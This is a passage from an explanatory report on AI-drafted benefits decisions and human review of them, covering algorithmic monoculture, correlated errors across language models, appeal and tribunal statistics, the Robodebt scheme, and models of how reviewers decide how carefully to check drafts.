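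They also tested this in an experiment where people estimated test-takers' maths scores. Women had done better than men. Participants who saw the combined average for men and women predicted that men would do better. When they saw separate averages, the difference between their predictions for women and men was too small to distinguish from zero. The results are preliminary, and the participants weren't reviewing drafts, but the findings suggest that an agency should measure disparities in the decisions its reviewers sign as well as in the drafts.

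### Many decision-makers with the same source of errors

The shortfall in the first example is systematic because every assessor uses the same tool. If 1,000 colleagues had written the drafts independently, some would probably have proposed too many hours and others too few. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that relying on a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one person. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

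If the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. When both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the runner-up on the same list, which may already have led the first to a poor choice. The second firm's own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

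The theorem doesn't apply directly to benefits, because granting one person's claim doesn't take another claimant out of the pool. The loss may also be modest in hiring, since *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on it in a related model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare isn't grave. The theorem is still relevant to draft review, because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose two officers working independently would each overlook the doctor's note in 20 percent of files like the caseworker's. Both would overlook it in only 4 percent. If both start from the same AI summary, which leaves the note out, they are more likely to both overlook it.

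Some evidence of shared errors comes from real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the algorithms recommended whether each employer should consider them. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent.

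The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of sharing a vendor, because the fictitious applicants were about equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues also did not observe how often recruiters overrode the recommendations.

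Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the common fear that monoculture shuts people out is mistaken when the number of jobs is fixed. If a shared algorithm rejects one candidate, another gets the job, so the same number of people end up without work. This defence is much weaker for benefits, because when an agency wrongly refuses a claim, nobody else receives the benefit instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a candidate would have a better chance with several different algorithms if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, and eligibility rules work more like that.

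They also note that people's errors aren't independent, because people share biases. Hiring managers, for example, tend to underestimate candidates with a non-native accent. Replacing a shared tool with many human drafters would therefore not remove every systematic error.

An agency could ask several AI models to check each draft, but the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

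### Who notices the errors, and can appeals repair them?

Claimants are unlikely to notice the shortfall in the first example. Someone who receives 18.5 hours doesn't know that the right figure was 20, and assessors working alone often differ by more than 1.5 hours. A tribunal hearing a single case might reasonably consider the award acceptable. The agency could find the error by randomly assigning some assessors to work without drafts. With 100 cases in each group, the 1.5-hour gap would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. A real test would need more cases, because real claimants' needs vary.

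The 300 people who lose 5 hours each in the second example have more reason to appeal, and so do people whose claims are wrongly refused in the other two. But appeals won't correct overpayments, and someone who sees only their own refusal can't detect a disparity like the one in the fourth example. To find one, the agency would have to audit both groups and compare how many wrongful refusals remain.

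An agency would also have to make these comparisons separately for each office, because it could miss a disparity if it combined them. Across all the pymetrics positions, black applicants were recommended about 90 percent as often as white applicants. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 80 percent can prompt scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact on black applicants in 10.6 percent of those with enough data.

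Disability benefits in England and Wales give some idea of how many decisions are appealed and overturned, although the figures don't concern AI drafts. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, says that since 2013 claimants have typically had to ask for an internal review before going to a tribunal, and describes this stage as a filter. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), follows 3.6 million initial decisions made after assessments between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked for an internal review of 20 percent of these decisions and appealed 7 percent. Tribunals overturned 65 percent of the decisions they heard, which was only 3 percent of all the initial decisions.

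People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist, so the 65 percent doesn't mean that most of the original decisions were wrong. The 3 percent isn't the share that were wrong either, since some people with good cases don't appeal.

Applying these rates to the second example gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss appeals could repair. Internal reviews would change about 32 of the 1,000 awards, the agency would concede about 13 more before a hearing, and tribunals would overturn about 30. Even if each of these 75 changes restored all 5 hours to someone who had lost them, they would recover only 375 of the 1,500 hours lost. Appeals also take time, and the number of open social security and child support cases was 63 percent higher in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

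Successful appeals don't necessarily stop an error from recurring. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to calculate debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases a tribunal was not satisfied that the debts were accurate, because the department had used averaging. The tribunal heard these appeals in private and didn't publish its decisions. A challenge at a higher level would have made the decisions public, but the department accepted the individual losses and continued averaging.

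The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies report significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. An agency with a faulty drafting tool would need similar procedures to correct an error for everyone after one claimant's successful appeal. A shared tool has an advantage here, since Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove because many outcomes depend on it.

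Detected errors can also be a poor guide to the number that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the number of undetected errors as

number of drafts × error rate × (1 − share of errors detected)

In the third example, reviewers detect 50 errors and miss 50. Suppose the agency doubles the number of drafts without hiring anyone, and rushed reviewers now detect 30 percent of errors. They will detect 60 of the 200 errors and miss 140. The agency will record 10 more corrections than before, while missed errors will have almost tripled.

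### When reviewers choose where to look

The examples are too simple because they fix reviewers' behaviour in advance, while real reviewers can check some drafts more closely than others. Fixing behaviour in advance is a common way to test a policy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-stamp payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors an AI flags, then tries 60 and 100 percent.

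Review could do more good than the third example suggests if reviewers concentrate on the most important cases. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong drafts would each do ten times as much harm as one of the other 80. Reviewers who correct 18 of the serious errors and 32 of the minor ones still correct half of all errors but prevent about three-quarters of the harm. Review could do less good if they defer to the draft when the stakes are high, as the experienced people in Harvey and Fischer's experiment did with advice.

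Reviewers may also check less as drafts improve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft by weighing the time against the cost of a missed error. The longer she checks, the more likely she is to find an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. She should keep checking until the chance that an error remains undetected falls to

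average minutes needed to find an error ÷ (minutes a missed error costs − minutes needed to fix it now)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. The formula gives 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes, and if 2 percent are wrong, for about 4 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. Better drafts save the worker time, but they don't make the final work more accurate until they are good enough not to need checking.

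This requires her to know how often the drafts are wrong. If the true rate is 10 percent and she believes it is 1 percent, she will check for less than a minute and miss errors in about 8.5 percent of drafts. She must also count the full harm of a mistake. A claimant might lose far more than 600 minutes' worth of income and time, while the caseworker who signed the letter hears nothing more about it. If she counts the harm as only 60 minutes, the formula gives 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, and checking isn't worthwhile at all. Errors that harm other people may therefore be the most likely to reach the final decision.

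Lijo has tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers, but interviews suggest that people make similar choices. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or after the AI had done well. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it caused a visible failure but often missed defects that produced no warning, even while feeling highly confident.

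Reviewers therefore pay more attention to high-stakes cases only when they can see the stakes, which doesn't help the claimant whose letter leaves out the doctor's note.
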